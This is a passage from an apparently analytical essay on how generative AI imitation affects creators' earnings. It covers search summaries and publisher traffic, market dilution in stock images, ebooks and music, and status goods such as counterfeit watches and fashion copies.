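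OpenAI, which supplied the imitations, had the clearest gain. CTech reports that ChatGPT's average weekly users passed 150 million for the first time that year, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the service had added a million users in one hour.

The wave is also weak evidence that imitations replace originals. A picture of someone's dog in the style of *My Neighbor Totoro* takes a minute to enjoy and doesn't replace a feature film. It might replace a portrait commissioned from an illustrator, so if anyone loses sales, it would mostly be illustrators rather than the studio whose style the picture imitates.

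### AI summaries and visits to publishers

A written answer to a question can replace the article it draws on more easily than a picture can replace a film. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that usually appear above the ordinary search results. They link to their sources, so in principle they could send readers to publishers as well as keep them away.

Early data suggested that Google's AI summaries take visits from websites. Fortune (2025) reported in July that, according to the Pew Research Center, 8 percent of users who saw a summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate of users who didn't see one. But Google decides which searches receive a summary, and it may choose questions that people can settle without visiting a website, so this comparison has the same flaw as comparing brands by how many fakes they attract.

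Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this flaw with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 American Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal results. The rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many of them left the study or evaded the software that Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

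Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose summary the extension had hidden. The share of searches that led to no outside click was 72 percent with the summary and 54 percent without it. When Google offered no summary, the two groups behaved almost alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later revision, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8 percent.

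These figures already include the exposure effect, because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks on links inside the summaries as well as on the ordinary results. Only about 8 percent of all clicks were on links inside the summaries. Naming the source is therefore not enough to protect it when the imitation has already given readers what they came for. Google has said that visitors who click through from pages with summaries are higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long they stayed or how often they left immediately.

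Measured in visits, the retained share is about 0.62 on searches with a summary and about 0.85 across all searches. The overall figure reflects that more than half of searches had no summary and that people did not search more often when summaries appeared. The loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often. For comparison, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which the median fall in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10 percent from a year earlier. The survey figure includes every other cause of lost traffic and covers a different set of websites.

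Fewer visits don't always mean less profit, because some of the missing readers would have glanced at a page and left. Others would have become subscribers, but Agarwal and Sen did not measure publishers' revenue. Their participants used desktop computers, and the experiment lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether publishers respond by producing less. Readers' satisfaction gives little reason to accept the lost visits, since people who saw the summaries found searching no easier and rated the results no better than people who didn't. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists a second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users.

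Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost the most visits. It received 0.12 clicks per search when a summary appeared above it, instead of 0.23. The best lines in the Chinese shoe market had gained from imitation because the fakes could not match them. A high search ranking did not protect publishers in the same way, because the summary could answer the question before the reader reached the first result. Refusing to let Google use an article may not help its publisher either. Agarwal and Sen point out that a summary can still appear without that publisher's work, and readers who are satisfied with it have no reason to click.

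## What happens when cheap new works crowd a market

Cheap new works can reduce what an original earns even if none of them closely resembles it. A crime novel competes with every other crime novel for readers' money and time. If the number of crime novels triples while spending on them rises by half, the average one earns half as much as before. This fall in earnings per work is called dilution, and it happens when the number of works grows faster than spending on them.

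### A shared pool of money

Suppose a music service pays out $1,000,000 of subscription money in a month, and its songs are played 1,000,000 times. Each play then pays $1.00, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Now suppose AI-generated songs add another 200,000 plays, but no new subscribers join. The same $1,000,000 is split across 1,200,000 plays, so each one pays about $0.83. A musician whose songs still get 10,000 plays earns $8,333 instead of $10,000.

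If the AI songs had replaced 200,000 plays of human songs instead of adding to them, the rate would have stayed at $1.00, but human musicians would have shared only $800,000. If the AI songs had brought in enough subscribers to add $200,000 to the pool, no musician would have lost anything. The loss therefore depends on how often people play the AI songs and how much new money those songs bring in, not on how many are uploaded.

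Customers who pay for each book or picture separately still have limited budgets, even though no formula divides the money. They also have to find a work among all the others, which gets harder as the number of titles grows.

Lead time does not protect an originator from dilution, because the works that crowd a market are already on sale when a new original appears. The retained share therefore applies from the first day. A retained share of 0.83 reduces the value of the book in the earlier example from $200,000 to about $167,000, however long a rival would need to imitate it.

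Low earnings also deter new works less than they used to. A novelist who expects to earn $5,000 from a year's writing may give up, but someone who can generate a novel for $81 will profit from one that earns a few hundred dollars. The number of works can keep growing until the average one earns too little to cover the cost of generating it, and that cost is far below what a human author needs to earn.

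### Stock images

Stock-image marketplaces license ready-made pictures, for example to a journalist who needs a photograph of someone filling a car with petrol. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of equally priced images, and the artist receives 33 percent of the price of each image used. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist earns about $1 per image.

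In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, it still banned AI images of real brands, so a search for "tennis ball" could return AI images while a search for "Starbucks" could not. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow search terms, 395 of them brands, and treated each term as a separate market.

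They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in the markets open to AI with changes in the markets closed to it. If monthly uploads rose by 100 percent under ordinary terms and by 10 percent under brand names, they would attribute only the difference to AI, because a general rise in demand for stock images should affect both groups. This works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI, and both had followed similar trends before the announcement.

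The table gives the effects from the seventh month onward, converted from the study's logarithmic estimates to percentage changes. Its figures for uploads and sales are larger than the 78 and 39 percent in the study's introduction, which are the logarithmic estimates multiplied by 100.

| Monthly outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% |
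| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sell | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The market grew, but the number of images grew faster than sales. Before the change, about 24 percent of new images in the ordinary markets sold. A fall of 5.6 points means that an image made without AI became almost a quarter less likely to sell. Since every image has the same price, that image's expected earnings fell by about as much, which implies a retained share of roughly 0.77. This figure is approximate because Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times. Most images sell once or never, so the error is probably small.

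Lower image quality does not explain the fall. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on images from before the policy to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that sold and one that did not, the model gives the higher score to the one that sold about 72 percent of the time. By this measure, the quality of new images rose by about 1 percent. Images made without AI also improved slightly, apparently because the artists who left had been producing weaker work. The score reflects what buyers liked before AI, so it may miss changes in taste.

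Variety also increased. AI images tended to differ from what a market already contained, although they often resembled one another. The size of the increase is unclear, because the study's introduction gives 28 to 35 percent while its main estimate works out to about 6 percent. Variety fell among images made without AI.

A flood of images can also shrink a market. In Goldberg and Lam's model, buyers have to put effort into searching. A wider choice attracts more buyers, but if too many of the new images are poor, searching becomes less rewarding and buyers leave. The rise in total sales suggests this did not happen in this marketplace. It reviews every submission and rejects poor or repetitive ones, which probably helped. A site that accepts everything might therefore do worse.

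AI production grew most in small markets, and in some niches it took over almost completely. The output of artists who worked without AI fell by about 17 percent in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement gave human photographers a way to set their work apart.

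Artists who stopped making images of tennis balls may have switched to photographing branded products, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the decline in ordinary images. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with a comparison group weighted towards the branded images least like the ordinary ones, and the results were largely the same. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) also found that illustrators on the Japanese art site Pixiv cut their uploads most where AI competition was heaviest, as a later section discusses.

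### What illustrators report

A marketplace's records leave out customers who stop buying pictures and generate their own. Illustrators who work on commission are more likely to lose customers this way than photographers who sell stock images, because an image generator also makes pictures to order.

In November 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose AI, 14 percentage points more than in 2025. More than half said their income had fallen over the past twelve months. Over 60 percent had received a brief or a set of reference images made with AI, and 36 percent had been hired to copy an AI-generated picture. In these copying commissions, the design came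 from AI and the illustrator only executed it, which reverses the division of labour that Burk's argument assumes.

These figures do not represent all British illustrators. In its call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators asked people to pass an open link around their networks and said it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. Illustrators who have lost work to AI have more reason to spend ten minutes on such a survey, so they may be overrepresented. But among those who answered, the true share who lost work could be higher than reported, because an illustrator never hears from a client who generates a picture instead of commissioning one.

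The 46 percent also includes both illustrators who lost one job out of fifty and those who lost nearly all of them. In a similar survey of about 600 British photographers, 58 percent had lost work to AI, yet respondents' income had risen by 10 percent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). So the illustrators' survey is good evidence that clients use AI in place of commissions, and that more illustrators are noticing, but we cannot tell from it how much of the fall in their income AI caused.

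### Three times as many books

About 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, took these counts from Amazon's search pages. They also ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost no books released before 2023, but more than half of those released in 2025. That matches the expected share if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, so large detection errors are unlikely.

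The growth varied widely by category. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books rose ninefold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold, while the category Amazon calls literature and fiction grew by only 30 percent.

Reimers and Waldfogel did not have sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely. They adjusted this number to estimate how many ratings each book would have six years after release. Books with detected AI received 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. Authors whose earlier books had done poorly were more likely to adopt it, and when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

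Because success is hard to predict, readers can gain even from an influx of mostly weaker books. Suppose 1,000 books appear each month and one in ten turns out well, giving readers 100 good books. If 3,000 appear and only one in twenty turns out well, the average book is worse but readers have 150 good ones. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern in the Amazon data, except among the top 200 books in each category, which showed no clear change. In categories where releases grew faster, the 700th most popular new book of the month became more popular than the 700th had been before.

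They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. Consumer surplus is the difference between what readers were willing to pay and what they paid. The 2025 figure is small compared with a tripling of releases, and it ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent under other assumptions about how readily readers switch between books.

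The same model also implies a loss for authors who do not use AI. Its parameter σ (sigma) describes how readily readers switch between books. At the baseline value of 0.443, about 44 of every 100 purchases of AI books replace purchases of other new books, and readers would not otherwise have made the other 56. If AI books make up a share x of purchases, then without them total purchases would be about (1 − x)^(1 − σ) of the present level. A gain of 7.2 percent corresponds to an x of about 12 percent. Human-written books make up the remaining 88 percent of today's purchases, but without AI books they would have sold about 93 percent of today's total, so they sell 5 or 6 percent fewer copies than they otherwise would. When readers find the books more alike, σ is higher, so readers gain less from having more books and other authors lose more. If σ is 0.75, readers gain only 3.2 percent and human-written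 books lose about 9 percent of their sales.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors. They tracked all 479,650 books released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, such as sports biography and romantic fantasy, and found that authors who had started before 2023 released more books from 2024 onward than they had before. Because this finding is based on output, an author who publishes as many books as before but earns less from each one does not count as displaced. Some authors may be publishing more because each book earns less.

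### What each novel earns

Some of the researchers behind the reading experiment described earlier have since measured revenue directly. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, mystery and horror, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched it to daily Amazon sales records from a large publisher. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

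Novels in which Pangram flagged more than 25 percent of the text as AI-generated made up 20 percent of titles but earned 11.3 percent of revenue. Novels with no detected AI text made up 62.9 percent of titles and earned 72.5 percent of revenue. The AI novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026, so the average for the whole period understates their current share.

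A few were hits. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. But an AI novel can make money without being a hit. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that Coral Hart, the romance writer mentioned earlier, sold about 50,000 copies across more than 200 novels in one year. An average of roughly 250 copies a title would rarely repay months of human writing, but it easily covers the cost of generating the text.

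In the sample, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. Some of that drop would have occurred without any dilution, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in it was new at the start, but most were not by the end. If 100 novels appeared every quarter, and each earned $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one, then after 13 quarters the number of selling titles would have grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold, even though each new novel earned exactly what the first ones did.

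Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of books at the same age is more convincing. For each novel, they counted any advance orders and sales in the first 90 days after release, then compared 2023 releases with 2025 releases. Revenue per title fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline is not only due to low-earning AI novels pulling down the average.

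The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per novel without AI text rose by 35 percent. AI text appeared last in this genre and was least common there, which is consistent with the dilution account. But readers may also have become more interested in fantasy in those years, and one genre is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Average revenue per title also rose in 2024, when AI novels were already spreading, then fell in 2025.

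Novels without AI text led AI novels in revenue share by 8.4 percentage points less in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Dilution should be stronger on Kindle Unlimited because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar title and authors share a common pool of payments. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that novels without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI releases and about 63 percent in those with the most. This is weaker evidence of dilution, because their share of the top places would shrink as their share of the catalogue did, even if no individual novel sold fewer copies.

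All of these comparisons are observational, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. Genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and the writers who published without it in 2025 were not the same group as in 2023. If weaker writers were the quickest to adopt AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, those who remained should have been stronger on average and earned more per book. Their revenue fell instead, which is harder to attribute to the change in the group. Dilution is a likely cause, though no study of books has yet had a comparison group as good as the branded images.

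The top-earning AI novels overlap more with existing books than other successful novels do. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. An example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases made up 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI novels, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning novels without AI text and 19.1 percent in prize-winning fiction. The overlap does not establish that any AI novel copied a particular book, but it suggests that much of the competition comes from works that recombine what earlier authors wrote.

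### How readers can gain while authors earn less

The two studies of books measure different outcomes in different groups of books, which may explain why they seem to disagree. One finds a benefit to readers and no displacement, while the other finds falling earnings.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | New ebooks in all 30 Amazon categories | Self-published genre fiction with some sales activity |
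| Text checked for AI | First 1,000 words | Whole book |
| Measure of success | Customer ratings, projected to six years | Revenue up to 90 days after release |
| Established authors | Released more books | Not studied separately |
| Books without AI | Use per title about constant | Revenue per title down in seven of eight genres |

Only the last row of the table shows a real conflict, and the choice of books explains it better than lower prices do. Reimers and Waldfogel include memoirs, textbooks and novels from established publishers, whose readers often want one particular book. Readers of self-published romance read many similar titles and often subscribe to Kindle Unlimited, so an AI novel can more easily replace a human one. A loss of 5 or 6 percent across all categories would be hard to see in a measure as noisy as customer ratings, while losses in the most exposed genres could be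 several times larger. Lower prices are an unlikely explanation because revenue in the sample of novels grew faster than the number of copies sold.

Readers and authors can also fare differently. A new book benefits its readers and its own author, but much of its revenue may come from sales that other books would have made. Readers had more to choose from in 2025, while authors of genre fiction probably earned less from each title. So far output has not fallen, but it may respond slowly to lower earnings. A novelist who started a book in 2023 had reason to finish it whatever happened to the market, because the work already done could not be recovered. Lower earnings would instead affect whether the novelist started another.

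### Music uploads and music listening

In music, AI now accounts for much of the supply but very little of the listening. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that the French streaming service first received more AI-generated tracks than human ones in mid-2026. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of plays, according to the company's own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

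Deezer estimates that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload many songs and have software play them to collect royalties. When royalties come from a shared pool, a fake play takes money from other musicians just as a real one does. Deezer does not pay royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent, and it has announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months.

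These rules keep dilution on Deezer small for now. If AI tracks had 3 percent of plays and Deezer paid for all of them, other musicians would lose at most 3 percent of the pool. If Deezer detects and excludes 85 percent of those plays, the rest would take less than half a percent, far below AI novels' share of revenue on Amazon. But Deezer's estimates depend on its own detection software, which it also sells to other companies. Any AI track the software misses is counted as human.

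Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it plans to let users remove them from search results before the end of 2026. Listeners therefore have to look for an AI song or arrive with one already saved. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One such track in a playlist of hundreds is consistent with a very small share of listening, but the finding means AI music reaches a wide audience where services do not restrict it.

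Musicians' organisations expect much larger losses. A study for CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, put nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues at risk by 2028. AI tracks would have to win a far larger share of genuine listening on Deezer for losses there to approach that level. Deezer's payment rules would not prevent such losses, because it withholds royalties from fraudulent plays, not from AI music as such. When a real subscriber chooses an AI song, the play earns money from the same pool as any other.

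## How imitation erodes status value, and what keeps it scarce

A crowded market lowers an original's earnings by dividing buyers' money among more works. Imitation can also lower the price a single buyer will pay for a status good, which people value partly because others see them with it. Luxury watches are status goods, as are paintings hung where dinner guests will notice them. These goods can lose part of their appeal once many people own something that looks the same.

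### Paying for a watch and paying for its label

Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, analyze how fakes affect a market for status goods, using watches as their example. A shopper can buy a genuine branded watch, a fake with the same label, or an unbranded watch. Shoppers know that the fake is no better made than the unbranded watch, but onlookers can't tell it from a genuine one, so its wearer gets the same prestige. That prestige falls as more people wear the label, whether real or fake.

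Competition drives the prices of fake and unbranded watches down to cost, which for fakes includes the risk of confiscation. People who care most about quality and prestige buy the genuine watch, those who care somewhat less buy fakes, and the rest buy unbranded watches.

Consider a shopper who cannot decide between the genuine watch and the fake. Both bring the same prestige, so the only reason to pay more for the genuine one is that it is better made. Its price, p, therefore equals the price of a fake, q, plus the value that this shopper puts on the better quality, V:

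p = V + q

Now consider a shopper who cannot decide between the fake and the unbranded watch. These are equally well made, so the only reason to pay more for the fake is its label. The value of the label's prestige to this shopper, S, therefore equals the difference between the price of a fake and the price of an unbranded watch, a:

S = q − a

If a label's prestige were worth more than the extra cost, more people would buy fakes, and the label would become more common until its prestige fell to match that cost.

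The table applies both conditions to invented numbers. The keenest buyer would pay $250 extra for better quality, and each further buyer would pay 10 cents less than the one before. Everyone values the label at $80, minus one cent for each person who wears it. A genuine watch costs $100 to make, an unbranded one costs $20, and the brand's owner sets the price that earns the most.

| | No fakes | Fakes cost $50 | Fakes cost $20 |
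|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine watches sold | 1,136 | 1,000 | 850 |
| People wearing the label | 1,136 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Value of the label's prestige | $69 | $30 | $0 |
| Price of a genuine watch | $225 | $200 | $185 |
| Brand owner's profit | $142,000 | $100,000 | $72,000 |
| Retained share | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Once a fake costs no more than an unbranded watch, the label's prestige is worth nothing at the margin. The genuine watch still sells for $165 more than an unbranded one, but buyers pay the whole difference for quality. If tastes differed, some people would still prize the label, but the brand's owner could not charge them for it, because a $20 fake would impress onlookers just as much. Selling fewer genuine watches would not make the label exclusive again, because more fakes would replace them.

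Owners of genuine watches lose from the fakes even though they pay less. When $50 fakes arrive in the example, the genuine price falls by $25, but the value of the prestige falls by $39. Buyers of fakes can gain because they get the prestige without paying for quality they don't want. Their gain depends on how much tastes differ. In the example everyone values the label equally, so fakes spread until $30 of prestige costs $30 and nobody gains by buying one. If some people value the label more than the last buyer of a fake does, they get it for less than it is worth to them.

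Grossman and Shapiro therefore find that fakes can raise or lower the welfare of the importing country as a whole. Fakes also compete with brands that would otherwise charge well above cost. But if brand owners have to pay to develop each new label, cheaper fakes usually reduce their profits and lead them to develop fewer labels. More buyers then share each label, which makes it less exclusive.

### When a style costs nothing extra

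With an image generator, a picture in a well-known illustrator's style costs about the same as one in no particular style. In the model's terms, q has fallen to a. A profile picture in that illustrator's style used to suggest that its owner had commissioned it, but people who know about image generators no longer have reason to think so.

The illustrator can still charge for quality, but perhaps not for long. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the brand keeps its quality premium because the fakes are always poor. If AI also closes the quality gap, V shrinks along with S, and the price of the genuine picture falls towards the few cents that the imitation costs. Only something the imitation lacks, such as a proven connection with the illustrator, could then support a higher price.

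### Does copying help fashion designers?

Some legal scholars think an industry can benefit when its products lose status quickly. American law protects a fashion house's logo but generally not the cut of a dress, so other firms may copy the dress if they leave off the logo. Raustiala and Sprigman (2006) argue in *The Piracy Paradox* that this copying helps explain why designers keep producing new clothes. In their account, a design becomes more desirable as fashionable people adopt it, then less desirable as everyone else does. Cheap copies and variations speed up both stages. Early adopters then want something new, and designers sell it to them. Raustiala and Sprigman call this "induced obsolescence".

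Raustiala and Sprigman's example is the Ugg, a sheepskin boot that was a must-have in 2003 and 2004. Other firms copied it widely, and by early 2005 fashion writers had declared the trend over. They quote the designer Miuccia Prada: "We let others copy us. And when they do, we drop it." They accept that copying can harm particular designers. But a house that sets a trend one season may follow one the next, so few designers know in advance whether a ban on copying would help them.

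In terms of the investment condition, this argument means that designers retain a lower share on each design but sell more designs. Suk and Hemphill (2009), in *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, object that buyers will anticipate the change. If a coat that stays in fashion for two years sells for $200, a sensible buyer will pay only $100 once copies are expected to make it look dated after one year. The buyer spends $100 a year either way, but the designer has to develop twice as many coats. Faster cycles are profitable only if buyers keep misjudging how soon their clothes will go out of fashion. Suk and Hemphill also doubt that copying ended the Ugg trend, since a change of season or a rival's new design can also end a trend.

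Their other main objection is that Raustiala and Sprigman treat close copies and shared trends as the same thing. The clothing chains Zara and H&M adapted current designs, while Forever 21 often sold near-duplicates. Between 2003 and 2008, Forever 21 faced 53 copyright or trademark suits, H&M two and Zara none. The firms whose dresses Forever 21 duplicates seldom duplicate other firms' work, so the argument that designers copy as much as they are copied does not apply to them. Close copies do the most harm to designers in the middle of the market, whose customers might buy either version. One accessory designer's revenue fell from $50,000 a month to $10,000 after an imitation appeared. By contrast, a $200 copy of a Christian Dior gown worth at least $15,000 probably did not reduce Dior's sales.

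Suk and Hemphill make the stronger argument about profit. The fact that designers keep working without protection does not show that copying helps them, and buyers do learn how long a fashion lasts. But Suk and Hemphill would ban only close copies and leave everyone free to join a trend, because good ideas for variations are spread among many designers. Most AI style imitation would be legal under that rule, so it would do little to help an artist whose style AI imitates.

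AI also removes the delay between original and copy that induced obsolescence depends on. Forever 21 needed about six weeks to bring out a copy, and during that time the original's buyers had something exclusive. If imitations of a new visual style appear on the day the artist first shows it, early adopters get no period of exclusivity, and the artist cannot charge them for it.

### Measuring the loss from overexposure

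Appel, Libai and Muller (2017), in *On the Monetary Impact of Fashion Design Piracy*, estimated how much a knockoff reduces the earnings of the design it copies. They collected several years of sales data from a large online retailer for 20 originals that had known knockoffs, seven of them handbags and the rest clothes and shoes. They built a model in which people hear about a design from its wearers and stop using it, or never buy it, once too many others have it. They used the sales data to set the range of the model's parameters, then ran 10,000 simulations for each group to compare the original's earnings with and without a knockoff.

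| Average effect on the original's earnings | Handbags | Clothes and shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs make the design better known | +19.2% | +6.4% |
| Buyers choose the knockoff instead | −1.7% | −3.0% |
| The design becomes too common | −54.5% | −13.6% |
| Total, including interactions | −36.5% | −8.9% |

The totals imply a retained share of about 0.64 for handbags and 0.91 for clothes and shoes. The loss on handbags comes almost entirely from knockoffs making the design common. Almost none comes from substitution, the industry's usual complaint, because the genuine bags cost about 40 times as much as the knockoffs and few people were choosing between them.

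These figures depend heavily on the model. Appel and colleagues had no sales data for the knockoffs, so they derived the rate of substitution from the difference in price, assuming that a much cheaper copy takes few sales from the original. In their model, people abandon a design only because it has become too common, so a change in taste could look like overexposure. Overexposure plausibly matters more than substitution for expensive handbags, but the figure of 54.5 percent is much less certain.

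Timing may explain why fakes raised sales of high-end shoes in Qian's Chinese study. In the simulations, a knockoff often helps the original at first, while the design is still becoming known, and harms it later, when too many people have the design. The sales gains in Qian's study were likewise largest just after the fakes arrived, and they were concentrated among little-known brands. A longer lead time is therefore not always better for a status good. In the published version, Appel, Libai and Muller (2018) find that delaying a knockoff by a few months may not change the original's value or may even reduce it, and that most of the benefit comes from delays of more than a year.

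The simulations confirm the undisputed part of Raustiala and Sprigman's argument, that copies can make a fashionable object unfashionable. But they follow one design at a time, so they do not test whether disappointed owners go on to buy the same designer's next design.

### Buyers of fakes and owners of the real thing

Grossman and Shapiro assume that people buy fakes for the prestige, and experiments support this for some buyers. In *Why Do Consumers Buy Counterfeit Luxury Brands?*, Wilcox, Kim and Sen (2009) distinguish people who want a luxury brand to fit in and win approval from those who want it to express their own values. In three studies, those who wanted approval were more likely to buy a fake, and seeing a fake reduced their preference for the real brand more than it did for the other group. Moral objections to counterfeiting affected only the people who wanted to express their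 values.

The difference nearly disappeared when the brand was hard to see. MarketingProfs' *Why Do You Love That Fake Bag So Much?* describes an experiment in which one group of women saw a fake Louis Vuitton handbag with a conspicuous logo and another group saw the bag without it. A bag with no visible logo does little to win approval, so women who wanted approval had little extra reason to buy the fake. Parsons and colleagues repeated part of the research with new data in 2025 and found the same pattern, according to FORRT's *Why Do Consumers Buy Counterfeit Luxury Brands?*, an entry in a database of replications.

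Commuri (2009) found that owners of premium brands in Thailand and India responded to counterfeits in three ways. Some abandoned a brand once counterfeiters copied it. Others stayed with the brand and stressed that they had owned it before it became common. A third group kept buying it but hid every sign of the brand, so that only people who knew it well would recognise it.

Two of these responses have counterparts among people who buy creative work. A collector may drop an illustrator whose style is suddenly everywhere, and the illustrator loses a sale. Another may point out that their print dates from 2015, before AI could have made it. That claim grows more impressive as imitations multiply, but it mostly raises the value of work the illustrator has already sold. Hiding the brand has no close equivalent for artists who are known by their style, because the style is the brand.

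### Which creative works carry status

Diners in a café rarely know who composed the background music, and readers of a web page rarely notice who took the photograph at the top, so neither the café nor the website gains prestige from paying a human for the work. Such works have no status value for AI to erode, which also means that status can't protect them when a cheaper substitute appears. *Artificial Creativity* (2025) draws a similar line between functional works, which AI can readily replace, and expressive ones, for which human authorship still matters to the audience. But expressive works can also lack status value, since a song can move a listener deeply through headphones without impressing anyone else.

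Gallery art is at the other extreme. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) observes that, to the market, a painting is "only an image" until gallerists, collectors and dealers accept it as art. An AI system can imitate the painting's appearance but cannot supply its exhibition history or bill of sale. Even sellers of AI art rely on provenance. At *Augmented Intelligence*, an auction of AI art, Christie's typically headed each lot with the human artist's name and year of birth. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) points out that a named human artist helps to authenticate a digital work and turn it into an asset.

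A signed edition works the same way on a smaller scale. A signed novel has the same text as the paperback, so buyers pay the difference for the signature and the limited number of copies. Generative AI doesn't make a convincing forged signature much cheaper or reduce the legal risk of selling one. In Grossman and Shapiro's terms, the fake still costs considerably more than the unbranded version, so the label keeps some of its value.

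Live events are scarce because a hall has a fixed number of seats. Some of their prestige can still be imitated, since an image generator can produce a picture of anyone in the front row of a concert for a few cents. A photograph may therefore impress strangers less than it used to, though the people who went will still know who was there.

Selling signed work protects only part of most originators' income. A novelist can sign a few thousand copies, but the other readers want the story, and an imitation can compete for them. Status also depends on recognition that beginners have yet to earn, so an unknown painter's signature adds little to the price of a canvas.

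### What people pay for human-made work

If AI makes competent pictures and stories abundant, human authorship might itself become a mark of distinction, as Burk expects. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting lower for beauty, profundity and worth when researchers told them that AI had made it. Some did so even while saying that they could see no difference between AI and human work. Music listeners enjoy AI songs, and may even prefer them, until they learn that AI made them, according to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026).

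But low ratings do not always lead to low payments. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans. GPT-4 wrote a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed that Brown had written it, and Abel and Johnson told the other half that ChatGPT had. They stopped the story at the midpoint and asked how much of a real 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing each would do for it. The pricing method gave participants no reason to understate or exaggerate.

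The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But it made almost no difference to how much money or typing time people would give up. Both groups offered about 18 cents on average, differing by a fifth of a cent, and their offers of typing time differed by less than 2 percent. Afterward, 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label had no significant effect on the offers.

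This is strong evidence against taking surveys at face value, but it does not rule out a premium in other markets. The participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended, whereas someone choosing a book in a shop might refuse to start one by ChatGPT. The stakes were also tiny. Most importantly for status, the participants made their choices in private. Abel and Johnson suggest that people may pay more for human work when they can display their values to others, as the buyer of a painting can.

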